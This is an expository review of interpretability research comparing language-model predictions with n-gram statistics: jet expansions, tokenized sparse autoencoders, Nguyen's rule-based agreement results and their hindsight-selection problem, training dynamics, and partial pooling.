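A truncated prediction also differs from the average that Suresh and colleagues calculate. If the whole input is "New", the model predicts how a text that begins with "New", perhaps a headline, would continue. The average for "New" comes mostly from occurrences in the middle of sentences. Cutting a text can therefore change the prediction in two ways, by removing useful information and by making the rest look like the beginning of a document. A large difference between the truncated and full predictions doesn't show which of these caused it.

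### Reading n-grams off the weights

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, extract n-grams without any text at all. Their method relies on the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Suppose a network has only two layers and both are linear, meaning that each one just multiplies its input by a matrix. Let E be the embedding, A1 and A2 the layers and U the readout. The identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged and represents the old value of the running sum. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

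U(I + A2)(I + A1)E = UE + U·A1·E + U·A2·E + U·A2·A1·E

Each term is a path from input to output. The first goes straight from the embedding to the readout, the next two pass through one layer each, and the last passes through both. The number of paths doubles with every layer, so a 20-layer model would have about a million.

Real layers are not linear, so a layer's output for a sum generally differs from the sum of its outputs for each part. Chen, Xu and colleagues handle this with jets, which are polynomial approximations of a function around a chosen point. They approximate the layer around each part of its input separately, take a weighted average of the results, and put everything the average misses into a remainder. Suppose a layer squares its input, and the input is the sum of 1 and 2. The simplest kind of jet uses only the layer's output at each point, which gives 1 and 4. With equal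 weights, their average is 2.5 and the remainder is 6.5, which add up to exactly 9, the correct output.

Chen, Xu and colleagues get bigrams by keeping only the paths that skip every attention head, so that the output depends on the current token alone. Evaluating these paths for every token in the vocabulary gives a score for each possible pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues had compared the simplest of these paths, from embedding to readout, to a bigram table. Others pass through a feed-forward layer. Paths through one attention head involve a second input token and give trigrams, which may have gaps between their tokens.

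Judging by the bigrams, the third feed-forward layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model, seems to help add "-ing" to words, and two layers in Llama-2-7B appear to share this job. The trigrams linked attention heads in OLMo's first layer to mathematical notation, dates and phrases such as "for use purposes". To check these results, the researchers removed individual components and measured the change in the model's scores for the corresponding n-grams. The scores fell every time, but the drops for the four attention heads they report ranged from 0.157 to 0.0001. A drop of 0.0001 changes the odds of a token by about a hundredth of a percent, which is very weak evidence that the head matters. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that other components may do the same work, and they note that they examined only some of the paths.

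The tables also change with training. Early in OLMo's training, the highest-scoring bigrams were nonsense such as "ICUirling", and later they included "at least". After Llama-2-7B was trained further on code, its table gave more weight to programming terms such as "getters".

A comparison of Llama-2-7B with its chat version is more contentious. Chat training reduced the model's score on ToxiGen, a test for toxic language, from 21.25 to 0, but the total probability of toxic bigrams fell by only 2%, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that chat training hides the model's toxic knowledge without removing it. As evidence, they report that the most provocative prompts still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original model. However, the bigrams leave out attention, so they would not reflect any change in how the model uses earlier text to avoid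 a toxic continuation. The bigrams can show that an association is still in the weights, but not how easily a prompt brings it out.

Chen, Xu and colleagues warn that the remainder may not vanish even with more accurate polynomials, because the approximations are made around separate parts of a layer's input, which can be far from their sum. They therefore describe an expansion as a way to rewrite the model rather than approximate it. For several GPT models, expansions came close to the original scores, with cosine similarities near 1 (a value of 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction). But those expansions covered all the layers and ran on complete sentences, so the results don't show that the bigram tables alone come close to the model.

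### Recording activations instead of tokens

A store can also hold a model's activations, the vectors the model computes while making a prediction. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) records, for every token in the vocabulary, the vector the model produces when given only a beginning-of-text marker followed by that token. This is the same procedure as truncated-context prediction, except that it stops partway through the network.

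They compared stored vectors with the ones the model produces from full texts. In GPT-2 small, a vector computed from the last three tokens generally approximated the full-text vector adequately at every depth. They also searched for the single-token vector closest to each full-text vector. More than 20% of the time, the closest vector belonged to the text's actual last token or a near-identical one, even in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

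These similarities matter for the study of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers inspect what activates a feature and often interpret the feature as a concept. Dooms and Wilhelm examined RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. They estimate that 35% to 45% of its features rebuild the vectors of common single tokens, and that almost 70% rebuild those of common bigrams. They classed more than half of the first 21 features for layer 8 as uninteresting, including those for "Pier", "told" and "With". A table with one row per token could replace the "told" feature, which might otherwise be interpreted as the concept of reporting speech.

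In layer 8, 24% of features did not respond to any single token, and a minority did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common n-grams of up to six tokens. This minority seemed more related to meaning. Dooms and Wilhelm then built the table into an SAE, so that the table supplied the current token's vector and the features only had to represent the rest. The new SAEs reconstructed activations equally well with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of their features responded to any single token. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 out of 5 for one design, but Dooms and Wilhelm caution that the sample is small.

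Similar activations do not guarantee similar predictions. A longer post on *Tokenized SAEs* explains that vectors from short n-grams do not match the full model's loss or accuracy. The table may miss only a small part of the vector, but that part may still determine which token the model predicts next.

### When corpus-built and captured stores disagree

Suppose "sat on the" occurs four times in a small corpus. "Veranda" follows three times, all in copies of the same story, and "bench" follows once. A store captured from a model trained on this corpus might have a row for "sat on the" that is very different from these counts.

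| Next token | Corpus-built store | Captured store |
|---|---|---|
| veranda | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| bench | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| floor | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| sofa | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| edge | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The total variation distance is 0.70 and the top tokens differ, probably because the model has learned from similar contexts, such as "sitting on the" and "lay on the", which a corpus-built store keeps in separate rows.

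| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The corpus lacks the context, but the captured store gives one token a high probability | The model generalises or computes the answer, or its training text contained a passage that the corpus lacks |
| A continuation is frequent in the corpus but has a low probability in the captured store | The model did not learn it, later training suppressed it, or the corpus is not the model's training text |
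| The corpus-built store continues a sentence, but a truncated context gives the start of a heading | The model treats the fragment as the beginning of a document |

If the corpus is the model's own training text, a missing passage can't be the cause. Both stores must use the same units for a fair comparison. Michaelov and colleagues counted whole words instead of tokens because the models they compared split text differently. A captured store normally uses its own model's tokens, so comparing stores from two models requires a shared vocabulary or a conversion to words.

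### Does a captured entry show that the model did no computation?

A captured entry may be the result of computation. Suppose a model has learned to add, and its whole input is "4817 + 2356 =". It answers 7173, and the store records this. The store will then match the model's answer whenever the sum appears at the end of a longer text, even though the model did the addition each time. A store built from a corpus probably has no row for this sum and would have to back off to a shorter context such as "=", which wouldn't help it predict the answer.

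This objection is correct for sampling, assigned probabilities and truncated contexts, since all three use predictions from the complete network. A model that agrees with these stores relies on short context, but it may still do a lot of processing. The objection applies less to jet bigrams from the direct path, which passes through no attention or feed-forward layer. But the direct path is only one part of the model, and the other parts may override it.

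Comparing the captured store with a corpus-built store of the same context length helps to separate the cases. If both stores match the model's prediction, counts from the corpus would have been enough to make it. If only the captured store matches, the last few tokens were enough for the model, but the counts were not, as with the sum. If neither matches, the model may have used earlier text, although truncating the context can also mislead the model.

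As the context gets longer, truncated-context prediction approaches the model's ordinary prediction, and the two are identical once the context includes the whole text. A 95% match would be striking with two tokens of context, but with 2,000 tokens it would be little evidence that a table could replace the model.

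## How often does a store give the model's own answer?

Nguyen (2024) found that, on simple children's stories, a corpus-built store with back-off and a small transformer rank the same token first at 57% of positions. Agreement rises to 78% if, for each token, one picks whichever of several hundred lookups is closest to the model's prediction. That choice requires seeing the model's prediction first, so only the 57% figure measures how well the store forecasts the model.

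### Rules made from patterns

Nguyen separates the form of a prediction from its selection. The form is a calculation that turns the context into a next-token distribution, such as looking up the last three tokens. Selection is the choice of which calculation to use for a given context. He wanted to see how well simple forms could describe a transformer's predictions, even without knowing how the transformer selects among them.

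His forms are rules that keep, drop or replace each of the last few tokens of the context, with a wildcard standing for any single token. The result is a pattern, and the rule's probabilities come from counting in the training text:

R(t) = count(pattern followed by t) / count(pattern followed by anything)

One of his test stories is about a rhinoceros named Roxy, who "loved to climb". Her name is two tokens, "R" and "oxy". Just before "climb", the rule closest to the model's prediction treated the last five tokens as follows.

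| Token | Operation | Contribution to the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| . | keep | . |
| R | drop | nothing |
| oxy | wildcard | any one token |
| loved | keep | loved |
| to | keep | to |

The pattern is a full stop, any one token and then "loved to", so it finds sentences that begin "She loved to" or "He loved to". It matches 279,605 places in the training text. If "play" came next in 70,000 of them (an invented number), the rule would give "play" a probability of 70,000 / 279,605, or about 0.25. Both the rule and the model did in fact rank "play" first, although the story continued with "climb".

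A wildcard keeps a token's position in the pattern, while dropping the token removes that position. With wildcards for both "R" and "oxy", the pattern would require two tokens before "loved" and would match "Her dog loved to" instead of "She loved to". The operations loosely imitate attention, in that keeping a token corresponds to attending to it and dropping it to ignoring it. A wildcard is for a word whose exact identity doesn't matter, which gives the rules some of the flexibility that ordinary n-gram lookups lack. The exact string "oxy loved" occurs only four times in the training text, so a plain store has very little data on what Roxy loved.

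Nguyen compares three families of rules. Suffix rules keep the last few tokens unchanged, so each is an ordinary n-gram lookup of a particular length. A larger family can also drop tokens, and the largest can also replace tokens with wildcards that match any token. With up to seven tokens of context, there are 8 suffix rules, 128 rules that keep or drop tokens, and several hundred rules in all.

### Agreement on stories and Wikipedia

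For the main experiment, Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, which is about 480 million tokens with his vocabulary. He ran it on 100 held-out stories, about 22,000 tokens. At every token, he selected the rule with the smallest total variation distance from the model's distribution. The baseline was back-off to the longest match.

| Predictor | Top-1 agreement, 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | Average distance, 7 tokens |
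|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-off | 30.0% | 48.7% | 54.6% | 56.7% | 0.466 |
| Best suffix rule | 30.0% | 52.2% | 61.5% | 65.6% | 0.381 |
| Best rule with dropping | 30.0% | 53.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% | 0.335 |
| Best of all rules | 30.0% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 78.0% | 0.274 |

The study's abstract gives 79% instead of 78% because that figure comes from selecting the rule with a different distance measure, the largest difference in probability for any single token.

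Nguyen repeated the test on Wikipedia with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, 4.4 billion tokens of training text and ten held-out sequences of 2,048 tokens each. Back-off agreed with this model on 43.9% of tokens when it used four tokens of context. With seven, it agreed no more often and its average distance was slightly worse, probably because many of the longer matches were too rare to be reliable. The best of all rules agreed on 65.0% of tokens, or 67.7% with the other distance (the 68% in the abstract).

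The model's top token was the actual next token 69.6% of the time on the stories. Back-off's 56.7% is the figure to compare with this, since neither involves looking at the answer. Nguyen calls the 78% remarkable because it is higher than the model's own accuracy, but the best rule is selected using the prediction it has to match, whereas the model predicts each token before seeing the right one.

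The distances have a practical meaning in speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster. A fast predictor drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and keeps some. In the standard version, the final text has the same distribution as text generated by the large model alone. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) explains that the probability of keeping a drafted token in this version is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two predictors. If the large model's generated text resembled the test text, the model would keep about 53% of back-off's drafts on TinyStories and 40% on Wikipedia. With the best rules, it would keep 73% and 61%. Nguyen's procedure can't achieve those higher figures in practice, because it has to run the large model to choose the rule, which drafting is meant to avoid.

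### Choosing the rule with the answer in view

Selecting rules with the model's answer in view can raise agreement with the model from 56.7% to 78.0%, a gain of 21.3 points. Choosing the best context length accounts for 8.9 of these points. Back-off and the suffix rules use the same counts, so this part of the gain comes purely from selection. Dropping tokens adds 5.5 points and wildcards add 6.9. These operations provide new information, but it too helps only someone who already knows which pattern to use.

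Trying many rules also increases agreement through luck alone. Back-off's prediction differs from the model's on 43.3% of tokens. Suppose that on each of these tokens, every additional rule has a 2% chance of predicting the model's top token, independently of the other rules. The chance that at least one of k additional rules predicts it is then 1 − 0.98^k.

| Additional rules | Chance that at least one agrees | Overall agreement |
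|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56.7% |
| 1 | 2% | 57.6% |
| 10 | 18% | 64.6% |
| 34 | 50% | 78.2% |
| 100 | 87% | 94.3% |

In this example, 34 nearly useless rules produce the whole increase, and the real study had several hundred. The calculation is unfair to Nguyen because his rules overlap heavily, so they tend to succeed and fail together, and because he selected them by distance, which doesn't guarantee the right top token even when some rule has it. But 2% may also be too low. All the rules draw on the same few words, so even a badly chosen one will often return a plausible token. The published figures don't show how much of the 21.3 points is luck.

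Nguyen acknowledges that a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its token a probability of 1, would always contain a perfect top-1 match. He argues that such crude rules would usually be far from the model's distribution. If the model gives two tokens equal probability, a rule that allows only one of them is at a distance of at least 0.5. His selected rules had a lower average distance, which fell from 0.381 to 0.274 as he allowed more kinds of rule.

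This defence partly succeeds. An average distance of 0.274 means that the selected rules often resemble the model's whole distribution, which is hard to achieve with single-token guesses. However, each family contains all the rules of the smaller ones, so the distance could not rise as the families grew. Only the size of the fall is evidence, and judging it requires knowing how far the distance would fall with the same number of irrelevant rules.

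Some of the selected rules are also close to single-token guesses. For the story about Roxy, Nguyen prints the rule he selected at each of 56 positions and how many matches it has in the training text. Twelve of these rules have five matches or fewer, and four have only one. When a rule with a single match happens to fit a confident prediction, there is little reason to think that the words in the rule influenced the prediction.

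Standard statistical corrections for choosing the best of many candidates don't solve this problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that when researchers scan many explanations of a model and report the best-looking one, the usual error margins are too optimistic. The simplest correction, dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates, works if one explanation is chosen for the whole test. Here, a different rule can be chosen for each token, and it need not match the model's prediction on any other token.

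### Why easy tokens dominate the average

Top-1 agreement counts every token equally, and many tokens are very easy to predict. Of the 2.12 million stories in the training text, 1.26 million begin with "Once upon a". "Rhinoceros" consists of four tokens, "rh", "in", "oc" and "eros". In Roxy's story, the model didn't predict "rh", but it predicted the other three tokens correctly. A store can also complete the word once it has "rh". Only one of the four tokens counted in the average reflects the choice of animal.

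Other corpora are similar. *Rho-1* (2024) trained TinyLlama-1B, a small open model, on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 validation tokens. The loss stayed low throughout training for 51% of tokens and fell noticeably for only 26%. The average loss over all tokens would therefore be a poor measure of what the model learned from the new text.

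The few hard tokens can have a disproportionate effect on the answer. *LoopCD* (2026) classes about 89% of the tokens that one reasoning model generated as easy, using a threshold on the model's scores. The researchers took solutions with correct answers and replaced a few tokens in each with random choices from the model's top three candidates. Replacing hard tokens reduced accuracy far more than replacing easy ones. A store that matched this model on every easy token would agree with it on about 89% of tokens but could still miss most of the choices that determine the answer.

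With an average of 56.7%, agreement could be the same for easy and hard tokens or very different. If half the tokens are easy, a store might agree with the model on about 57% of each half, or on 95% of the easy half and only 18% of the hard half. The second case seems more plausible for an n-gram store, but Nguyen doesn't report agreement by difficulty. The same uncertainty applies to the 78%.

### Stable predictions fit the rules better

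Nguyen also asked which predictions the rules describe well. He trained the same model five times on the same stories, changing only their order. For each context, he measured how much the five models disagreed by averaging the total variation distance between their predictions over all pairs, which he calls the model variance. In contexts with low model variance, the model's prediction also tended to be close to that of one of his rules.

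The main test used about 6,000 seven-token contexts from the training text, ranging from very rare to very common. The table gives the R² of a straight-line fit to each relationship, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means the line explains none of the variation.

| Relationship | R² |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the context and distance from the exact seven-token lookup | 0.35 |
| Model variance and distance from the exact seven-token lookup | 0.52 |
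| Model variance and distance from the best suffix rule | 0.74 |
| Frequency of the context and model variance | 0.11 |

The model's predictions were closer to the exact lookup for frequent contexts, as expected, since training pushes the model towards the counts it sees most often. But frequency was a fairly weak guide to how close a prediction would be. For contexts that occurred only once, predictions ranged from almost matching the exact lookup to having almost nothing in common with it. Many of the predictions that matched poorly were close to the lookup for a shorter suffix of the context, which suggests that the model was doing something like back-off. The pattern was nearly the same for about 6,800 six-token contexts from Wikipedia.

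Hindsight is less of a problem in this experiment than in the agreement table. There were only 8 suffix rules to choose from, and a single rule had to fit the average of all five models, so a lucky match with one training run would not have been enough.

Part of the relationship is a mathematical necessity. For any rule, the distance between two models is at most the sum of their distances from the rule. Averaged over all pairs, this gives

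model variance ≤ 2 × average distance from the rule

If the model variance is 0.6, no rule can have an average distance below 0.3, so unstable predictions can't fit a single rule well. Empirically, stable predictions usually do fit one, even when their context is rare. This doesn't follow from the bound, because five models could in principle all learn the same complicated function and agree with each other while disagreeing with every n-gram rule.

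The reason stable predictions fit is less clear. Simple statistics of the training text may determine them, or many of them may be easy. If all five models are almost certain of "time" after "Once upon a", the model variance must be near zero, and any sensible lookup will return "time" too. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, provide some evidence for the second explanation. They compared five training runs of Pythia, a set of open models, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs agreed most closely on frequent tokens, on function words such as "the" and "of", and on tokens that were very easy for the finished model to predict. They differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

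This also casts doubt on Nguyen's suggestion that unstable predictions are noise. If the same holds for his models, the unstable predictions include a large share of the words that carry the content of a text. However, difficulty can't fully explain the instability, because Fehlauer and colleagues found that, apart from the very easy tokens, a token's difficulty made little difference to how closely the runs agreed. A better test of the criterion would compare stable and unstable contexts for which the model is equally uncertain. A stable prediction that spreads its probability over ten verbs in the same proportions as the counts would be much stronger evidence than a stable prediction of "time" after "Once upon a".

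Even when a context is frequent, the model's predictions for it may not match the store's, because that context almost always appears inside a longer one during training. Nguyen demonstrated this by training a second transformer that could use only the current token. When he gave both transformers single tokens, the restricted one's predictions were much closer to the bigram counts than those of the one trained on long contexts.

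### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would settle how to select the rule before anyone looks at the model's prediction. It could work like this.

1. Train a selector on one set of documents to predict which rule will be closest to the model. The selector may use the context and the counts, including how long each match is, how often it occurs and whether different rules agree.
2. Freeze the selector and apply it to new documents without showing it the model's predictions.
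3. Score the selector and plain back-off on the same tokens.
4. Report the results separately for easy and hard tokens.
5. Repeat the original hindsight selection on predictions that the rules should not be able to explain.

If the frozen selector reached 75% on TinyStories, most of the gain from selection would be predictable, and the rules would come much closer to explaining the model's predictions. If it reached only 58%, the hindsight figure would be weak evidence of how the model chooses. Either way, researchers would need to find out what the selector uses, including whether it mostly disambiguates.

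Scoring both methods on the same tokens makes the comparison more precise, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes, because some texts are harder than others for every method. Measures of token difficulty should use the model or the text, such as the probability of the model's top token or whether the token begins a word, because grouping tokens by how well the store does would make the results circular. It would also help to know how often two training runs of the same model agree on the top token. If they agree on only 85% of hard tokens, it makes no sense to expect a store to match the model on 95% of them.

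The control in step 5 would directly measure how often rules match predictions by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which standard methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It warns that interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights, and argues for testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. For n-gram rules, one could pair each context's rules with the model's prediction from another place in the text. A stricter version would swap predictions only between contexts that end in the same token, so that the wrong prediction would at least be grammatical. If the best of several hundred rules still agreed with the swapped predictions half the time, a result of 78% would be much less impressive.

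Researchers already use parts of this design for other purposes. *Hybrid Spark* (2026) describes a selector for speculative decoding. Its n-gram drafter proposes tokens that followed an earlier match, and a simple statistical model (logistic regression) estimates the chance that the large model will accept each one. Its inputs include the length of the match and whether other matches continue in the same way. The developers fit it once for each large model, using text that the model has already generated. When a match was longer than 30 tokens, the large model accepted over 99% of the drafted tokens. This shows that the context alone can be enough to identify a reliable lookup. But the selector only assesses a proposed continuation, which is easier than choosing among hundreds of rules, and very long matches are easy cases.

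*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) offers a useful way to score rules, by measuring how well a collection of them predicts when a feature inside the model is active. The rules are similar to Nguyen's patterns with gaps, such as "Vancouver" followed later by "speaks" and then "English", but they come from the weights of attention heads. Precision is the share of the rules' positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of active cases that the rules catch. Adding rules can therefore lower precision even when it raises recall. A collection that applies everywhere would catch every active case but would also make many false predictions.

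An easier check would be to select each rule using the prediction of one of Nguyen's five training runs and score it against another run's prediction. This would remove matches that depend on quirks of a single run. It would not replace a frozen selector, because the two runs make nearly the same prediction on stable tokens, so each rule would in effect still be chosen using the answer it is scored against.

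### Evidence from larger models

As of late 2026, no one appears to have repeated the rule-set test on a larger model. Michaelov and colleagues study many more models, but they measure correlations with n-gram probabilities instead. They cite the earlier result as a match of up to 68–79%, depending on the dataset and on how one calculates the best rule for each token. This is accurate, but a reader could easily miss that calculating the best rule requires the model's answer.

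*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It compares Pythia models with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia, and finds a correlation of 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. These models were trained on the Pile, so Wikipedia counts are an imperfect substitute for their training text. In contrast, the agreement of Nguyen's best rules changed by little more than a point across his three model sizes. The two results are compatible because, as a model moves away from any one fixed store, a person who can choose among hundreds of rules in hindsight may choose different ones.

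The original figures also have no error margins, and each comes from a single training run, except in the stability experiment. Nguyen published the datasets and n-gram counts but not the code for the experiments, so repeating them would require some reconstruction, though he describes the models and training in detail.

Nguyen doesn't expect rules of this kind to describe the most capable models. He thinks that writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, for example, requires a conceptual understanding that literal associations between tokens can't provide. His rules also leave out anything a model learns from the prompt. He speculates that rules about categories of words might explain more than rules about individual tokens, but he leaves open whether anyone could find a correct and reasonably small set of them.

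## How does the match change as a model trains and grows?

Early in training, a language model's predictions resemble the simplest possible store, a list of word frequencies. As training continues, they resemble stores with longer and longer contexts. Michaelov and colleagues found this order in every model they tested. They used 1,418 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Most were transformers, but some were Mamba and RWKV models, which work without standard attention.

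### From word frequencies to longer contexts

Michaelov and colleagues calculated the correlation between model and n-gram log-probabilities at each checkpoint. The correlation with single-word frequencies peaked first, followed by bigrams, trigrams, 4-grams and 5-grams. The correlation with shorter n-grams fell as the correlation with longer ones rose.

A second analysis predicted each model's log-probability for a word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. The weights on these quantities changed in three phases.

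| Phase | Weight on frequency | Weight on 5-gram probability | Variance explained by all three quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply | Dips slightly below zero | Peaks at 86–98%, depending on the model |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | Falls sharply |
| 3 | Changes slowly | Changes slowly | Levels off in models below about 0.5 billion parameters, and stays above 50% in all |

The study's abstract correctly reports that three simple heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance in model behaviour. That figure comes from the peak of phase 1, when the model has learned little except which words are common. The figure in the last row is the relevant one for a finished model.

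In earlier work, Chang and Bergen (2021) found in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* that models predicted first from word frequencies and then, loosely, from bigrams. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, tracked this progression up to 5-grams in five training runs of a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters. After 100 training steps, 99.8% of the tokens the model wrote were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, when its predictions were closest to word frequencies, 86.5% of its completions contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000 steps, it generally wrote coherent sentences. The sampling method favoured likely tokens, which exaggerates the repetition.

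The five runs were most similar to each other when their predictions were closest to word frequencies. They then diverged until around the 5-gram stage and converged again during the rest of training. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can generalise beyond bigrams in somewhat different ways. The differences were small, however, since the correlation between runs stayed above 0.95 after step 1,000.

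The timing of the phases is harder to explain than their order. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 sizes went through them later. The amount of text doesn't explain the timing either. The Pythia models processed about 2 million tokens per step and the other models about 0.5 million, yet the other models generally needed fewer steps to enter each phase.

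Michaelov and colleagues found that fully trained models still give extra probability to frequent words, even after accounting for 5-gram probability. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that fully trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models each encode the overall frequencies of tokens along a single direction in their internal vectors. In Pythia, this direction is absent before training and appears within a few thousand steps.

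Michaelov and colleagues describe the extra weight on frequency as a bias. It may also be good statistics, because 5-gram counts are unreliable when the context is rare, and it then makes sense to rely partly on something more general.

### Larger models move further from short contexts

Nguyen observed the same shift with a different measure. While training his TinyStories model, he tracked the total variation distance between its predictions and those of the closest of his n-gram rules. For rules with up to four tokens of context, the distance fell at first and later rose again. For rules with six or seven tokens, it was still falling when training ended.

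The closest rules also became better at predicting the actual next token, even after their distance from the model had stopped shrinking. Nguyen concludes that the model gets better at selecting rules as it trains. But because he selects the rules closest to the model, they will tend to predict better whenever the model does, whatever the reason.

Making the model larger has a similar effect to training it for longer. Nguyen trained three sizes of model for one pass through each corpus. This table shows the average distance from the closest rule for the smallest and largest models.

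| Corpus and model size | Up to 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 160 million | 0.692 | 0.460 | 0.347 | 0.275 |
| TinyStories, 1.4 billion | 0.718 | 0.486 | 0.359 | 0.274 |
| Wikipedia, 160 million | 0.737 | 0.527 | 0.445 | 0.397 |
| Wikipedia, 1.4 billion | 0.768 | 0.543 | 0.446 | 0.388 |

The larger models' predictions are further from the short rules than the small model's, and about as close to the seven-token rules. The larger models are also clearly better at predicting text. Their top token was correct 66.9% of the time on TinyStories and 54.9% on Wikipedia, compared with 63.2% and 50.0% for the small model. Very little of this improvement can have come from matching the rules more closely.

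Michaelov and colleagues' results are consistent with this. By the end of training, large and small models had similar correlations with the longer n-grams, but the small ones remained more strongly correlated with the short n-grams. In the regression, larger models put less weight on word frequency and more on 5-gram probability. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* instead reports a lower correlation with 5-gram scores for a larger Pythia model. These results can both be true because a 5-gram score partly reflects how common the word is. If a larger model relies less on frequency, its overall correlation with the score can fall even though it uses more of the information that only the 5-gram provides.

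The three quantities lost the most explanatory power in the largest Pythia models late in training, when these models were starting to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues infer that the large models were using more complex cues. Some of those cues could be n-grams longer than five words, which the analysis left out.

### A sign of overfitting

A model overfits when it keeps getting better on its training text but gets worse on new text. Researchers usually detect this by testing the model during training on text they have set aside. Nguyen found a way to detect it using the training text alone.

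He trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for ten epochs, or passes through the text, enough to make it overfit. At intervals, he measured its loss with the full context and with only the last one to seven tokens. With the full context, the loss on the training stories kept falling while the loss on new stories rose. With two to seven tokens, both losses eventually rose and stayed close together.

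Nguyen's explanation is that the model uses its limited capacity to memorise whole stories, at the expense of what it had learned about short phrases. Suppose a training story continues "loved to" with "climb". A model that has memorised the story can predict "climb" from the full text. Given only "loved to", it has to rely on its estimates of how often "play", "climb", "sing" and other verbs follow that phrase, and those estimates get worse as it memorises. On a new story, the model can't use what it memorised, so the worse estimates hurt its predictions there too.

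The resulting test takes little compute and requires no held-out text. During training, developers measure the model's loss on short fragments of the training text and stop training when that loss starts to rise.

The evidence for this test comes from one model on one simple corpus. Before relying on the test, developers would need to know how often it wrongly indicates overfitting. A model can get worse at continuing isolated fragments without overfitting, for example if it increasingly treats them as the openings of documents. The test is also less relevant to models that see most of their training text only once, since they have less opportunity to memorise it.

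### Weighing long contexts against short ones

The back-off rule in Nguyen's baseline uses only the longest match, however rare it is. A statistician would usually combine long and short contexts, giving the long one more weight the more often it has occurred. *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (Kapatsinski, 2026) tested whether a transformer does this.

Partial pooling estimates a quantity in one context by averaging the value observed there with the value across similar contexts. It is adaptive because the weights depend on the data:

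estimate = w × (value in this context) + (1 − w) × (value across similar contexts)

w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of times the context has occurred, and k is the variance within a context divided by the variance between contexts. If similar contexts behave very differently, k is small and the estimate relies mainly on the context itself.

Suppose token A has followed a long context every time, but follows the shorter context only 30% of the time, and k is 5.

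| Times the long context has occurred | Back-off's probability for A | Partial pooling's probability for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 45 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

For the experiment, Kapatsinski invented a language in which every string has three tokens. The first is one of 110 tokens new to GPT-2, the second is X or Y, and the third is A or B. Each new token appears only before X or only before Y. A few are common and most are rare. The chance of A depends partly on the second token and partly on the first, so a predictor can use the short context (the second token alone) or the long one (both tokens).

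He trained GPT-2 on 1,000 strings at a time and fitted a hierarchical regression, a standard statistical method for adaptive partial pooling, to the same strings. He then checked how far each model's predictions moved from the observed frequencies for the long context towards those for the short context.

After one epoch, GPT-2 predicted differently after X than after Y but treated all contexts ending in the same token alike. By epoch 20, it distinguished the individual long contexts. In between, GPT-2, like the regression, relied more on the short context when the long one was rare, and less when the long contexts differed more from each other. Its predictions were closest to the true probabilities at epoch 11, when the effect of rarity was also strongest, but they were still generally less accurate than the regression's. By epoch 40, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect,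 because GPT-2 relied on even the rarest long contexts.

This last stage resembles the overfitting in Nguyen's experiment, since in both cases prolonged training made the model rely too much on specific contexts. But the exact peak at epoch 11 is less certain, because Kapatsinski notes that the effect of rarity does not decline after peaking if one measures probabilities as log-odds. That result depends on including contexts that were always followed by the same token.

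GPT-2 behaves more like an interpolated n-gram model than a back-off model. Interpolation, which Jelinek and Mercer introduced in 1980, averages the predictions of long and short contexts with weights that depend on frequency. If large models do the same on ordinary text, a back-off baseline that uses only the longest match will differ from them most where that match is rare. Some of that difference will come from the crude back-off rule, so an interpolated store would be a fairer baseline.

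The experiment doesn't establish that large models behave this way. The language had only two possible endings, and Kapatsinski generated it with the same kind of regression he used for comparison. He also compared only predictions, and he points out that a model could implement partial pooling in many ways.

### Two good predictors of the same text

A high correlation late in training is weak evidence that a model uses n-gram statistics, because any two good predictors of the same text must correlate. "York" often follows "New" in English, so a good n-gram store and a good language model will both give "York" a high probability after "New", whatever happens inside the model.

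A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the store's log-probability for each word is the true log-probability plus an error, and so is the model's. The errors have the same variance E and are unrelated to each other and to the true values, which have variance V. The correlation between store and model is then

r = V / (V + E)

If E is a quarter of V, the correlation is 0.80, and the store explains 64% of the variance in the model's log-probabilities. This exceeds the 50% minimum that Michaelov and colleagues report, even though the two predictors in this example have nothing in common except that both are fairly accurate.

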